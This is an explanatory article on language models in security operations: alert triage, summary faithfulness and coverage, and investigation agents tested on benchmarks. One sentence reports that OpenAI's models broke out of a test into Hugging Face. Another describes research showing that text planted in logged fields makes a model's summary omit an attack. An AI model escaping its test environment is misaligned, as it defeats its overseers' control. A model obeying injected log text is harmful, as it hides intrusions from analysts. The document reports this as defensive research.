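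Sommer and Paxson's other reasons include how much normal traffic varies from hour to hour, which makes unusual activity common and mostly harmless. Detectors also flag abnormal activity without showing what it means for the organisation, a problem they called a semantic gap. Good public data was also scarce, so researchers could not evaluate detectors properly. They recommended that researchers choose a narrow task, keep false alarms low, and work out why a detector succeeds or fails instead of only reporting its score.

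An organisation can start using a language model without labelled traffic of its own, though it still needs some to tune a threshold. Language models can also explain an alert in plain words, which narrows the semantic gap, but the explanation may be wrong, as when Llama 3 mistook a protocol number for a port. Teams now often use models on the output of a conventional detector, where the base rate is higher, instead of on raw traffic. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, supports this use. Its *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) describes a SOC platform that triages alerts and shows analysts the most important ones. The organisation in that example comes to trust the platform to suppress false positives, which is safe only if somebody keeps checking what it suppresses.

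Evaluation has improved less. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies from 2015 to 2026 on AI for screening alerts, and only a few had evidence from production use. Most of the systems that piece together an attack from several alerts had been tested only on public benchmarks or in simulations.

CISA's alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (30 November 2026) reports numerous US incidents in which attackers used language-model agents to work faster and against more targets. This raises the base rate, but not enough to make a detector on raw traffic precise. With 200 malicious flows in a million instead of 20, the detector in the first case would still have a precision of only 1.9%. The speed of such attacks probably matters more, because a missed or delayed alert does more harm when an intruder needs minutes instead of days.

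### When a false alarm can stop a process

On a safety-critical network, a false alarm may do much more harm than wasting an analyst's time, especially if the detector can block traffic. Suppose a water utility's control network carries 100,000 connections a day and suffers one attack a year. A detector with 95% recall and a false positive rate of 0.01%, a hundred times lower than in the raw-traffic case, would have a 95% chance of stopping the attack, but it would also block ten harmless connections a day, or 3,650 a year. Blocking would do more good than harm only if the average wrong block did less than about 1/3,800 as much damage as the attack.

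In control traffic, the same machines exchange the same commands all day, so a detector might achieve an even lower false positive rate there. But the connections most likely to look abnormal are the rare ones, such as an engineer logging in from an unfamiliar computer to deal with a fault, and those are among the worst to block.

Nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, published the voluntary *Principles* on AI in operational technology on 3 December 2025. They write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, because it may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and a hallucination could give operators false information. "Safety" here means physical safety, so the sentence applies to a decision such as whether to shut down a boiler.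 It does not rule out a language model that summarises alerts for the utility's SOC.

CISA and its partners expect operators to use language models mostly on business networks, possibly with data exported from the control network. Their example uses for that level include anomaly and threat detection. They prefer designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI system lasting access to it. They also warn that AI alarm errors can cause unnecessary downtime or safety incidents and can distract operators into further mistakes. They tell operators to compare a system's false positives with the base rate, as in the two worked cases. Any AI system that controls equipment should have a person in the loop, and the plant should be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual control.

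Later guidance mostly concerns agents. On 1 May, CISA (2026) announced joint advice from six agencies, which the Australian Signals Directorate published as *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to critical systems. *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, from the same month, is more permissive, allowing AI to run response procedures for several incidents at once if people approve high-impact actions. It also warns against replacing human judgement where a decision could affect a safety environment. In July, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into the AI platform Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again advised organisations to begin with lower-risk uses and to give agents more autonomy only as evidence of their reliability grows.

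*Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlines a future NIST guide that may go further. Its examples of AI that infrastructure operators might use include agents that respond to security incidents autonomously, within tested limits. It also lists fail-safe operation and predictable behaviour among the requirements, and the randomness of language models makes predictable behaviour difficult to achieve. The note, from April 2026, is only a plan and sets no rules.

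Human approval takes time, which is a disadvantage against an attacker who uses agents. In its November alert, CISA suggests reducing this delay by naming in advance the people who may carry out containment steps that the organisation has already approved and tested. A water utility could, for example, confirm during a drill that the pumps keep running when it cuts the link between its business and control networks. The operator on duty could then cut the link on a single credible alert, because a false alarm would leave the office without some data for an hour but would not affect the water supply.

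## Summarising alerts and incidents

One practitioner interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) said that SOC analysts spend significant time filling in report templates and summarising alerts. Some teams have tried using a language model for part of this work. A summary can describe raw traffic, explain one alert, or report on an incident that people have already investigated. The model works from different evidence in each case, so readers have to check each kind of summary differently.

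| Summary | What the model receives | How a reader can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Description of traffic | Decoded packets or logs | Compare each statement with the packets |
| Explanation of one alert | The alert and the record behind it, sometimes with background on the addresses | Compare the values with the record, then judge whether they are really unusual |
| Incident report | The ticket, with the analysts' notes and actions | Compare each sentence with the notes |

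For the test alert from testmyids.com, a description might state that the server returned 39 bytes, which the web log confirms. An explanation might state that the reply contained the line that Suricata's rule looks for, which anyone can check by reading the rule. If a machine-learning detector had raised the alert, there would be no rule to read, and the language model could only suggest plausible reasons. An incident report might state that the machine's owner confirmed the test. Only the ticket contains that fact, so if the analyst recorded it incorrectly, even an accurate summary will repeat the mistake.

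### Faithful but incomplete

Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert (2026), in *DeepFaith*, define faithfulness as the share of a report's claims that the evidence supports. They also measure how much of the evidence the report includes, here called coverage:

```
faithfulness = supported claims in the summary / all claims in the summary
coverage     = facts from the evidence in the summary / all facts in the evidence
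```

A hallucination lowers faithfulness, and an omission lowers coverage. An invented alert shows why the second is harder to notice. The record behind it has three lines:

```
02:10–02:14  10.0.4.23 → file server      212 failed logins as "backup"
02:14        10.0.4.23 → file server      1 successful login as "backup"
02:15–02:21  file server → 198.51.100.7   1.9 GB sent to an outside address
```

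One model produced this summary of an incident: "An office computer failed 212 times to log in to the file server and then succeeded. The server sent 1.9 GB to an outside address. The attacker took the password from a leaked list." The record contains no evidence that the password came from a leaked list, so only three of the four claims are supported and faithfulness is 75%. Coverage is 100% because the summary includes all the key facts in the record.

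Another model's summary reads, "An office computer failed 212 times to log in to the file server. The failures stopped at 02:14." Both claims are true, so faithfulness is 100%, but the summary contains only one of the three facts and omits that the failures stopped because the attacker got in.

An analyst who checks the first summary will look for the leaked list, fail to find it and delete the sentence. The same check on the second summary will confirm both sentences, and the analyst may close the alert as a failed attack. Reading all three lines would reveal the problem, but a real incident can have thousands of lines.

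Programs that check summaries for omissions are still weak. In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) built 80 pairs of summaries, with one summary in each pair leaving out a particular fact. They scored each checker by the chance that it rates a summary with the omission as more suspect than one without it, so guessing would score 50%. The best of eight existing kinds of checker scored 64%.

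Their own method changes the fact in the source text and measures how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the summary. In the invented alert, a program could replace "1 successful login" with "1 failed login". This would make the first summary less probable but hardly affect the second. The method scored 76% to 83% with four open models, but a simpler version fell to about 60% when the researchers subtracted the effect of rewording the source. Someone also has to specify the fact to test, which is most of the difficulty in a SOC.

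Summaries of patient records have the same problem. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch et al., 2026) cites a review of 147 AI-written summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and only 5 hallucinations. Its method learns from old summaries which sentences in the notes doctors usually consider worth including, then checks whether a new summary covers the most important ones. In a test on 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, at least one of two clinicians confirmed an average of 5.6 of the ten most likely omissions in each summary, compared with 3.3 when GPT-5-mini judged importance instead. Newer models evidently still leave out information that experts want.

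A SOC could train a similar checker on its closed tickets. The checker would learn the analysts' habits, though, including whatever they regularly forget to write down.

Automatic scores can also contradict each other, so a SOC could reach opposite conclusions depending on which one it used. *ACE* (2026) describes a small test of a system that interprets Suricata alerts. A language model judge gave the output a perfect 1.0 for faithfulness, but the hallucination score was 0.67, where lower is better.

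Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, ran GPT-4o-mini on synthetic logs and found that an attacker can make a summary leave out the attack by placing text in logged fields. Summarising was the most affected of the three tasks they tested.

### Describing building-control packets

Sharma and colleagues' 2024 BACnet study is an early example of the first kind of summary. They wanted to help analysts who monitor buildings but do not know the protocol well. A program decoded each packet and looked up the devices involved in a database, so the model received a name such as "AC-100 Server room temperature setting" as well as a number. A second database supplied a short description of the command. The system also searched the BACnet standard for relevant passages and kept the one that shared the most keywords with the packet.

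Adding context raised Mixtral's informativeness rating from 3.18 to 3.63 out of 5, while accuracy stayed almost the same. Mixtral could already restate a decoded packet correctly, so the context mainly helped it write something more useful.

All 19 packets had set off alerts, but the model did not receive them, and its summaries describe the traffic without judging it. For example, the summary of the server room packet does not mention that 100 degrees, Fahrenheit or Celsius, would be dangerous for servers. A reader who knows buildings will notice this danger at once, but a new analyst, whom the system was partly meant to train, might miss it.

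The system also adds context for every packet, so a long capture can exceed the model's context window, which Sharma and colleagues list as a drawback. Their result therefore applies to a few packets around an alert, not to a day of a building's network traffic.

### Explaining one flagged flow

GPT-4 and Llama 3 had done little better than guessing as detectors, so Houssel, Layeghy and colleagues (2025), in *eX-NIDS*, gave them a different job. A conventional detector flags a flow, and the language model explains why it looks malicious. In the basic version, the prompt contains an instruction and the flow record, with 43 fields. The full version adds three kinds of context:

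- the definition and unit of each field
- the names of the protocols, which the record gives only as numbers
- the location, known bad history and earlier connections of the two addresses

A program fetches all of this from ordinary databases. The longer prompt raised the cost of 1,000 explanations with GPT-4 from $5.75 to $10.37.

Two experts scored explanations of 50 malicious flows on three criteria. An explanation was correct only if every argument in it was valid. It was consistent with the features if it used the record's values and definitions properly, and factually consistent if it did not invent or miscalculate anything. The table gives the percentage of explanations that passed.

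| Model | Prompt | Correct | Consistent with features | Factually consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Basic | 26 | 84 | 42 |
| Llama 3 70B | With context | 36 | 100 | 90 |
| GPT-4 | Basic | 40 | 96 | 78 |
| GPT-4 | With context | 80 | 100 | 92 |

The context removed most of the invented facts from both models' explanations. It also doubled GPT-4's share of correct explanations, a gain too large to be chance. With only 50 flows, Llama 3's gain from 26% to 36% could easily be chance. Llama 3 had all its facts right in 90% of cases, but its reasoning was still usually poor.

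Even the example that Houssel and colleagues publish to show the improvement contains poor arguments. In the network flow it shows, an outside machine sent 1,247 bytes to a web server and received 2,406. GPT-4 describes this as a significant amount of data and suggests possible data theft, but many web pages are far larger. It also lists the presence of both opening and closing flags as unusual, but every normally completed TCP connection has both.

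GPT-4 then treats the duration, more than 71 minutes, as a possible sign of lasting unauthorised access. The record does give a duration of 4,294,920 milliseconds, but it also gives an average speed of 200,000 bits a second, and 1,247 bytes at that speed take only 50 milliseconds. Two other duration fields give 47 milliseconds. The large number is exactly 47 below the most whole milliseconds that a 32-bit counter of microseconds can hold, so a small negative duration probably wrapped around. GPT-4 accurately reported a wrong value. A program that compared the duration with the speed would have caught the error.

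The explanation's best evidence is that the source address had a history of guessing SSH passwords and had connected to the same server before. Both facts came from the databases, and an analyst could have read them in a two-line table.

The test covered only malicious flows, and the prompt stated that the detector had flagged them as malicious. The models therefore never had to recognise a false alarm. In the earlier triage example, 72% of the alerts marked as serious were false, and a model given this prompt would probably explain every alert as an attack. The basic explanation of the same flow lists port 80 and a high source port as suspicious, but almost any unencrypted web request has both. It would be safer to also ask the model for the most likely harmless cause and for the evidence that would distinguish it from an attack.

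### Fifty incidents at Google

The best evidence on incident reports comes from Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*. They worked with 18 of Google's security analysts, 12 of whom had more than ten years of experience. They used 50 real incidents from 2022 and 2023, ten each of cloud intrusions, cryptomining, exposed credentials, malware and phishing. The tickets were closed, and each had a summary that an analyst had written at the time.

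Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, received everything in each ticket except its summary. The prompt asked for two or three factual sentences, without technical words, that a junior colleague could understand. They had to cover what happened, what the investigation found, what people did about it and the current status.

In the first experiment, 15 analysts read tickets and chose between the human summary and the model's, without knowing which was which. They preferred the human one in 128 of 211 comparisons, or 61%. The researchers then sorted the reasons the analysts gave.

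| Incident | Preferred the human summary | Model's summary left out important details | Model's summary contained errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud intrusion | 67% | 23% | 51% |
| Cryptomining | 49% | 26% | 42% |
| Exposed credentials | 60% | 38% | 43% |
| Malware | 79% | 62% | 40% |
| Phishing | 49% | 24% | 34% |
| All | 61% | 35% | 42% |

Some errors were small, such as giving an incident's internal code name as the name of the malware. Others changed the meaning, as when one summary implied that malware had been stopped before it ran, though its first stage had run and only the second had been blocked. Another said that a project's owner was working to improve security, which the ticket did not mention. Omissions could matter just as much. One summary left out that the investigation had found no sign of anyone using an exposed key, which is probably the first thing a manager would ask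 about.

Omissions were much more common for malware than for the other incidents, but the differences in errors between incident types could be due to chance. The prompt may partly explain the omissions, because malware investigations depend on technical details and the model had to avoid technical words and fit everything into three sentences.

Analysts credited the model's summary with relevant details in 87 comparisons (41%), and in many of these the human summary lacked them. They found factual errors in human summaries only 9 times (4%). One analyst said a human summary contained "hallucinations", apparently thinking that the model had written it.

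These percentages count the problems that analysts mentioned when explaining a choice. Nobody checked every claim against the ticket, so the real error rate may be higher. The 211 comparisons also cover only 50 model-written summaries, each read about four times.

In the second experiment, analysts wrote 67 summaries from scratch and edited 75 drafts by the model. They reported correcting at least one factual error in 59% of the drafts. Half of the drafts needed changes to 27% of their text or more, and a quarter needed almost none. Editing was easier than starting from scratch for 48% of the drafts and harder for 17%. Editing took 250 seconds on average, compared with 310 seconds for writing from scratch, but the difference could be due to chance.

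In an earlier blog post, Google (2024) reported that its staff wrote summaries 51% faster with generative AI. It also estimated that a thorough summary can take nearly an hour. The summaries in the experiment took a few minutes, and the analysts may have spent most of that time reading an unfamiliar ticket. A model may save more time on long reports, or for an analyst who already knows the case.

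Two other analysts then compared the edited drafts with the original human summaries. They preferred the edited version in 116 of 150 comparisons (77%) and the original in 17, and judged the rest equal. This is the study's most encouraging result, but the model's drafts may not explain all of the preference. Analysts wrote the originals on busy working days, while those in the experiment had instructions on what a good summary contains and no incident waiting. The raters did not compare the edited drafts with the 67 summaries written from scratch under the same conditions, which would have separated the effect of the drafts from that of the conditions.

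The analysts who edited the drafts were less enthusiastic. Of 13 who answered a survey, 7 preferred to start from a draft and 5 preferred to write alone, mostly because they had to hunt for errors in the drafts. One also valued writing as a way to check whether they had followed every lead.

Kramer and colleagues conclude that the model may lack the security reasoning it would need to work alone. That reasoning includes deciding which of many notes matter and recognising when a later note has overturned an earlier guess. Some of the errors, such as attributing one person's advice to another, look simpler, and a stronger model would probably make fewer of them. The researchers also expect better models and prompts to help. The rates they report are therefore a poor guide to the models of 2026, but the experiment is easy to repeat. A SOC can give a current model 50 of its closed tickets and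 have analysts compare the results with the original summaries. The researchers suggest that teams keep reviewing a sample of the summaries once a system is in use, because tired analysts may let errors through.

### Making a summary easier to check

Letting programs supply the figures helps, because language models miscount packets. In eX-NIDS, Llama 3 made mistakes converting milliseconds to seconds even with all the added context. *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (2026) describes a strict version of this approach for industrial sensors. An ordinary detector decides whether the process changed, the instrument is failing or the data was corrupted in transit, and the model only words the explanation. A program then checks that the text states the detector's cause and no other, that every number in it appears in the evidence, and that the recommended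 action fits the cause. If the text fails any check, the operator receives a fixed template instead.

A number can pass this check and still be wrong in its sentence. For the invented alert, "212 successful logins" would pass because 212 is in the record, even though it counts failed logins. It is safer for the program to insert the number with its label, "failed logins: 212", and for the model to write only the text around it.

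Another measure is to link every claim to its record. In *Detect First, Explain Later* (2026), GPT-5-mini explains anomalies in an industrial control system. It receives only the detector's structured output and has to cite the identifier of each rule that the system violated. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), on money-laundering alerts, requires every paragraph to cite at least one evidence identifier and checks that each identifier exists. A reader can then look up a claim in seconds. Checking that an identifier exists does not establish that the record supports the claim, so someone still has to compare them.

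Phan and colleagues staged attacks in several steps on a test network and had Llama 2 13B, a model from 2023, write reports on them. When the model received the evidence with little preparation, the evidence supported 68% of its claims. The figure rose to 86% when the evidence came in labelled fields and the model was told to stay within it, and to 92% when a program also rejected weak reports.

The system accepted reports that scored at least 80% for faithfulness, so up to a fifth of the claims in an accepted report could lack support in the evidence. That evidence came from the team's own detector. If the detector mistook a harmless backup for data theft, a report could repeat the mistake and still score 100%.

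Links can also help with omissions if a program lists the important records that no sentence cites. For the invented alert, it would note that the second summary does not cite the successful login or the 1.9 GB transfer. This works well for three lines, but with thousands, something has to rank the records by importance first, as Lin and colleagues do for hospital notes.

A fixed list of required fields gives more direct protection. In *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026) used 13 published guidelines and interviews with 15 practitioners to draw up a checklist for SOC reports. Its items include whether the event is still going on, whether each communication succeeded or failed, and what role the device plays on the site. Checking the second item would have exposed the missing login. The practitioners also wanted a clear conclusion on whether the alert is real and how urgent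 it is, since many reports only list facts.

The evidence for required fields is mixed. Gemini's prompt in the Google study listed the questions to answer, but analysts still complained of missing details in 35% of comparisons. A program should therefore check that every field is filled in, and the length limit should leave enough room for all the answers. Phan and colleagues also tested a plain template that copied evidence into fixed fields. Its rate of invented events was 5.2%, compared with 21.4% for the model with little preparation, but 22.5% of its results were missing critical evidence. A fixed form cannot record something its designer did not expect, so it works best alongside a short free-text summary.

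People can also disagree about whether a report meets a requirement. When an experienced practitioner and one of the researchers applied a draft of Okada and colleagues' checklist to ten real reports, they agreed on only a little over 60% of the items.

Finally, a summary should state what nobody examined. The practitioners Okada and colleagues interviewed wanted reports to give the scope and assumptions of the analysis, so the next team would know where to continue. The money-laundering system likewise makes its model list missing evidence separately from the evidence for and against. There is little experimental evidence that this prevents mistakes, but it takes almost no extra work.

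Stating which logs were searched matters most when a report gives good news. "No evidence that anyone used the exposed key" can mean that an analyst searched three months of access logs, or that the logs no longer existed. A model that receives only that sentence cannot distinguish these cases. The ticket therefore needs a field for the logs the analyst searched and the period they covered, and a program should copy that field into the summary unchanged. In the invented alert, the record covers the network but not the file server. A good summary would add that nobody has yet checked which files left the server or whether the intruder is still logged in.

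## Investigating an incident with tools

A summary can only draw on evidence that somebody has already collected. If nobody has checked what an intruder did after logging in, an agent with access to the logs can search them. It works in a loop, running a query and using the result to choose the next one.

### The investigation loop

Suppose that in the invented file-server case the SOC has a single alert, for the failed logins. An agent might proceed as follows.

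| Question | Query | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Did any login succeed? | Logins as "backup", 02:00 to 03:00 | 212 failures, then one success at 02:14 |
| What did the server do next? | Flows from the file server after 02:14 | 1.9 GB to 198.51.100.7 |
| Has any other machine contacted that address? | Flows to 198.51.100.7 in the past 30 days | 10.0.7.8 did, nine days earlier |
| What happened on 10.0.7.8? | Logins and alerts for that machine | One login at an unusual hour, no alerts |

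After two queries, the likely explanation is that someone guessed a password that night. The third result suggests that the intruder had been inside the network for nine days, so the agent has to revise its explanation and look at an older machine. It keeps querying and revising until it decides it has enough evidence, then writes a report.

Jajodia and colleagues built an agent of this kind for SIABENCH, their benchmark of incident investigations. In one example, the agent has to find out whether anyone scanned for open ports. It opens a command line and runs tshark on the capture. The output lists repeated connection attempts from 172.20.10.4 to many ports on 172.20.10.5, but it is too long to use directly, so a program splits it into five parts. The model summarises the first part, updates the summary with each remaining part, and plans its next command from the final summary. NetAgent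 runs a similar loop with separate copies of a model for planning and for writing code.

Investigation systems differ in how much they leave to the model. In some, people write all the queries in advance. In others, the model is given questions and writes the queries to answer them. The hardest case is investigating a machine when the model also has to work out what to ask.

### Fixed queries, then a model

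*Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (Cadet, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the first kind. Fixed queries run over the logs and return totals and ranked lists, such as the most frequent alerts or the accounts that logged in from each address. A search program then picks the seven results most similar in meaning to the analyst's question, and the language model uses them to answer it.

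One test case, an infection by a fake authenticator program, has 3,694 log events. Three of the query results are enough to identify the machine, its user and the malicious download:

| Query | Result |
|---|---|
| Suricata alerts | 10.1.17.215 set off rules for malware posing as Microsoft Teams |
| Logins through Kerberos, the Windows network login system | 11 events for the account "shutchenson" from 10.1.17.215 |
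| File downloads | 4 requests from 10.1.17.215 to 5.252.153.241 for the script 29842.ps1 |

No single source is sufficient. The alerts do not identify the user, and the login records contain nothing suspicious. The model connects the two through the address they share.

For comparison, the researchers gave models as many of the raw events as would fit, starting with the earliest. Claude Sonnet 4 received 158 events, or 4.3% of the total, and its recall (the share of the reference answers it found) fell from 100% to 50%. All the models missed the attackers' servers, which appeared only in later events. The comparison puts newer models at a disadvantage, because GPT-5.2 received only 22 events, the same number as GPT-4, although its generation has a much larger context window. Even so, a model that reads a log from the start until it runs out of space will often see only events from before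 the attack.

The full test covered 17 malware infections, 94,948 log events and 129 questions. The table gives average recall, along with precision on questions that have several correct answers, such as which outside servers the malware used.

| Model | Recall | Precision on questions with several answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94% | 76% (107 of 141) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 89% | 75% (90 of 120) |
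| Llama 3.1 70B | 81% | 65% (71 of 109) |
| Cisco Foundation-Sec-8B | 71% | 30% (50 of 169) |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 31% (66 of 212) |
| GPT-5.2 | 68% | 29% (65 of 221) |
| GPT-4 | 67% | 28% (65 of 234) |
| GPT-5-mini | 64% | 27% (59 of 221) |

Recall does not penalise wrong additions. In one infection, GPT-5.2 named five addresses as the malware's control servers, but only one was correct and two belonged to Microsoft services. A SOC that blocked all five could cut its own staff off from those services. The precision figures also exclude this answer, because the question had only one correct address. However, the reference answers list only confirmed indicators, so some additions counted as wrong may be real. In the IcedID case, the system found a second control domain that the published solution had left out.

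The GPT models' low scores warrant some caution. On the IcedID case, all four listed 32 indicators, of which 3 were correct, and their results are identical on several other cases. Models released years apart are unlikely to agree this closely by chance. The cause may be a shared setting in how the system prompts or scores them.

The queries are probably the main reason to expect lower recall elsewhere. Cadet and colleagues developed them on the kinds of attack in the test and adjusted them when they missed something. For example, IcedID's installer came from a Google storage address. The usual filter removes Google traffic as noise and would have hidden the whole infection, so the researchers rewrote it. Another query returned only the top ten addresses and missed the eleventh control server. An analyst facing a new attack would not know about such a gap. The queries cover 16 of the roughly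 200 techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Every test case also contained an infection, so the results do not show how often the system would flag a healthy machine as infected.

The second test was a staged attack on a Windows network, with nine queries written for it. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3 each identified 25 of the 26 attack steps, and no model reported a step that hadn't happened. The models had to connect separate records. For example, one log showed a request for a certificate in the administrator's name, and another showed that an ordinary user had received it, which let the attacker log in as administrator. The models received the logs in five-minute windows. When Claude received all fifteen minutes at once, its recall fell from 96% to 62%, partly because some data no longer fit and partly because it summarised the steps instead of listing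 them.

### When the model chooses its own commands

In SIABENCH, the model chooses its own queries. The benchmark's 25 incidents come from free training platforms for security analysts and include network captures, copies of computer memory, malicious files and phishing emails. Jajodia and colleagues tested 11 models on 229 questions. A model fully solves an incident only if it answers every question about it correctly.

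| Model | Average share of questions correct | Incidents fully solved, of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.7% | 8 |
| GPT-5 | 80.7% | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71.0% | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 57.9% | 3 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 49.3% | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23.3% | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.0% | 0 |

An incident has about nine questions on average. If errors were independent, a model that answers 81.7% of questions correctly would get all nine right about 16% of the time, or in 4 incidents out of 25. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 8, so its errors were concentrated in certain incidents. This is probably because some incidents are harder than others and one wrong answer can cause the next.

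Results also varied by tactic, the attacker's goal at each stage. The table covers tactics with at least ten questions.

| Tactic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance (looking for targets) | 92% | 92% | 100% | 90% |
| Exfiltration (taking data out) | 85% | 54% | 83% | 92% |
| Command and control | 74% | 52% | 76% | 64% |
| Credential access (stealing logins) | 73% | 45% | 64% | 86% |
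| Initial access (getting in) | 74% | 57% | 71% | 67% |
| Execution (running malicious code) | 65% | 53% | 81% | 81% |
| Defence evasion (hiding) | 54% | 51% | 74% | 74% |

All four models were good at spotting scans, which leave an obvious pattern of repeated connections. The two newer models improved most on execution and defence evasion, which often require decoding disguised scripts or taking files apart. Smaller differences mean little, since reconnaissance has only 12 questions. GPT-5's 90% there is not a whole number of correct answers out of 12, so the newer models' percentages are apparently based on different question counts.

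The way models fail has also changed. GPT-4o gave up on 26% of the questions and answered 19% wrongly, while GPT-5 gave up on fewer than 1% and answered 15% wrongly. An analyst can see when a model has given up, but a confident wrong answer looks just like a right one. The number of steps a model takes may help identify wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged about 4.5 steps on questions it answered correctly and about 7 on those it got wrong. GPT-5 shows no such clear difference, so a SOC would have to check this for its own model.

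Weaker models often took shortcuts. When asked who was scanning a network, some named the address with the most packets, which may just be the busiest server. Two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, also tried a newer case about a compromised industrial control device. Each answered 4 of its 10 questions correctly, a poor result, though 10 questions are too few for firm conclusions.

### Triage with and without the evidence supplied

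Jajodia and colleagues ran a separate test on 135 alerts from Snort and Suricata, 55 of them real attacks and 80 false alarms. For each alert, the agent received the alert text and a piece of the capture of about 10,000 packets, and had to decide whether it was a real attack. The table combines the test's two datasets.

| Model | Real attacks recognised, of 55 | False alarms recognised, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
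| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54 | 73 |
| GPT-5 | 52 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 51 | 68 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47 | 46 |

GPT-5 dismissed three real attacks and Claude only one, but Claude would have sent seven false alarms to an analyst. GPT-5's recall of about 95% is the same as in the earlier example of 1,000 alerts a day, where that recall meant dismissing about two real attacks a day. Its false alarm rate was much lower than the 10% assumed in that example, although with 80 examples the true rate could still be as high as 4%.

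These results probably overstate performance in everyday triage. The traffic came from public laboratory datasets, including CICIDS2017, and the models may have seen these datasets in training. One dataset also keeps harmless and malicious traffic in separate captures, so a model could classify the whole capture instead of the alert. Most importantly, the agent received the relevant traffic without having to search for it.

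In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) made the agent find the evidence itself. They replayed four days of recorded activity from a test network into a SIEM (security information and event management system), the database where a SOC collects and searches its logs. The agent received 1,247 alerts, one at a time, and could search the SIEM for the rest. The researchers tested five common ways of organising GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. All five dismissed at least 40% of the 225 attack alerts, and the worst dismissed 70%. The simplest and cheapest, which made at most three searches before deciding, performed best.

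Empty searches explain many of the missed attacks. The agent that chose each search based on the previous result dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned records, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. GPT-4.1 mostly treated an empty result as evidence that the alert was harmless, although it may have searched for the wrong account or the wrong hour. This error is hard to notice in everyday use because most alerts are harmless, so the dismissals are usually right.

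Tsegai and colleagues then built a new agent, AIDA, which may dismiss an alert only if it has found positive evidence of harmless activity or has searched thoroughly enough. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts on the same data and wrongly escalated only about 12 harmless ones. However, they designed it after studying the mistakes on these same alerts. The sample also has an easy pattern, in which two detection rules for web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A script that escalated every alert from those two rules would have missed only 5 attacks and raised no false alarms, beating AIDA. Neither result would carry over directly to most real networks, where harmless web errors are common, so the finding about empty searches is more useful than the scores.

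### How an early mistake spreads

In the file-server case, suppose the agent's first search stops at 02:14:00, and the successful login came twenty seconds later. The agent finds 212 failures and no success. It concludes that the attack failed, so it has no reason to check what the server did next and never finds the 1.9 GB transfer. Each later decision is sensible given the first result, and the report reads as a competent account of a failed attack.

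An early error can also carry into later queries. If the agent names the wrong machine as infected, it will search for that machine's logins, downloads and connections, and the results will be accurate but about the wrong machine. In SIABENCH, this kind of dependency between questions was the most common cause of failure for both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The agent's own thoughts can make the problem worse, because SIABENCH's summariser receives the agent's current thought along with each command's output and keeps what seems relevant to it. If the thought is wrong, the summary may leave out the line that would have corrected it. Summarising still helps considerably with long outputs. Without it, GPT-4o ran out of context in 11 of the 25 incidents, and GPT-5, which never ran out, still did somewhat worse on network captures.

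The risk of a mistake also grows with the number of steps. An investigation with nine questions, at about 4.5 steps each, takes around 40 steps. Even if each step is right 99% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake is about one in three. Many mistakes only produce an error message, and the agent tries again, but a plausible wrong result can go unnoticed.

Asking the GPT-4.1 agent to check its own work did not help. In one design that Tsegai and colleagues tested, the agent reviewed its decision before finishing, which corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong. In another, the agent wrote and answered checking questions, which corrected 25 wrong decisions but made 132 right ones wrong. The agent made most of the changes in the first design without any new evidence, so in those cases it was only reinterpreting what it had already read.

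In AIDA, a separate agent reviews the proposed decision and the evidence without seeing the reasoning behind the decision. Another agent then makes the final decision or asks for another round of searches. It corrected 31 wrong proposals and reversed no right ones. A SOC can get some of the same benefit by having a second agent investigate the alert without the first agent's notes and comparing the results, although both may make the same mistake if the logs are incomplete.

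### Following an alert and finding a silent intrusion

An agent starts from an alert, but many of an intruder's actions don't raise one. On the file server, the intruder might have created a scheduled job that opens a new connection every night. An agent that follows the login alert could correctly explain the stolen password and the data transfer, and recommend a new password for "backup", but miss the scheduled job, which would let the intruder back in the next night.

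In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested agents on ten servers that they had broken into with complete, realistic attacks. They designed the attacks so that only 30% to 40% of the attacker's actions set off alerts. In one, the attacker guesses the administrator's password, installs a cryptocurrency miner and sets up three separate ways to restart it. Each agent received a copy of the server's disk and a security product's alerts and scan results. It had to explain the intrusion, list the server's weaknesses and write a repair plan.

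The researchers scored 23 models on 280 checkpoints each, with separate marks for finding problems and planning repairs. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 72.4%, with 79.0% for finding problems and 65.7% for planning repairs. No model found and repaired everything on any server.

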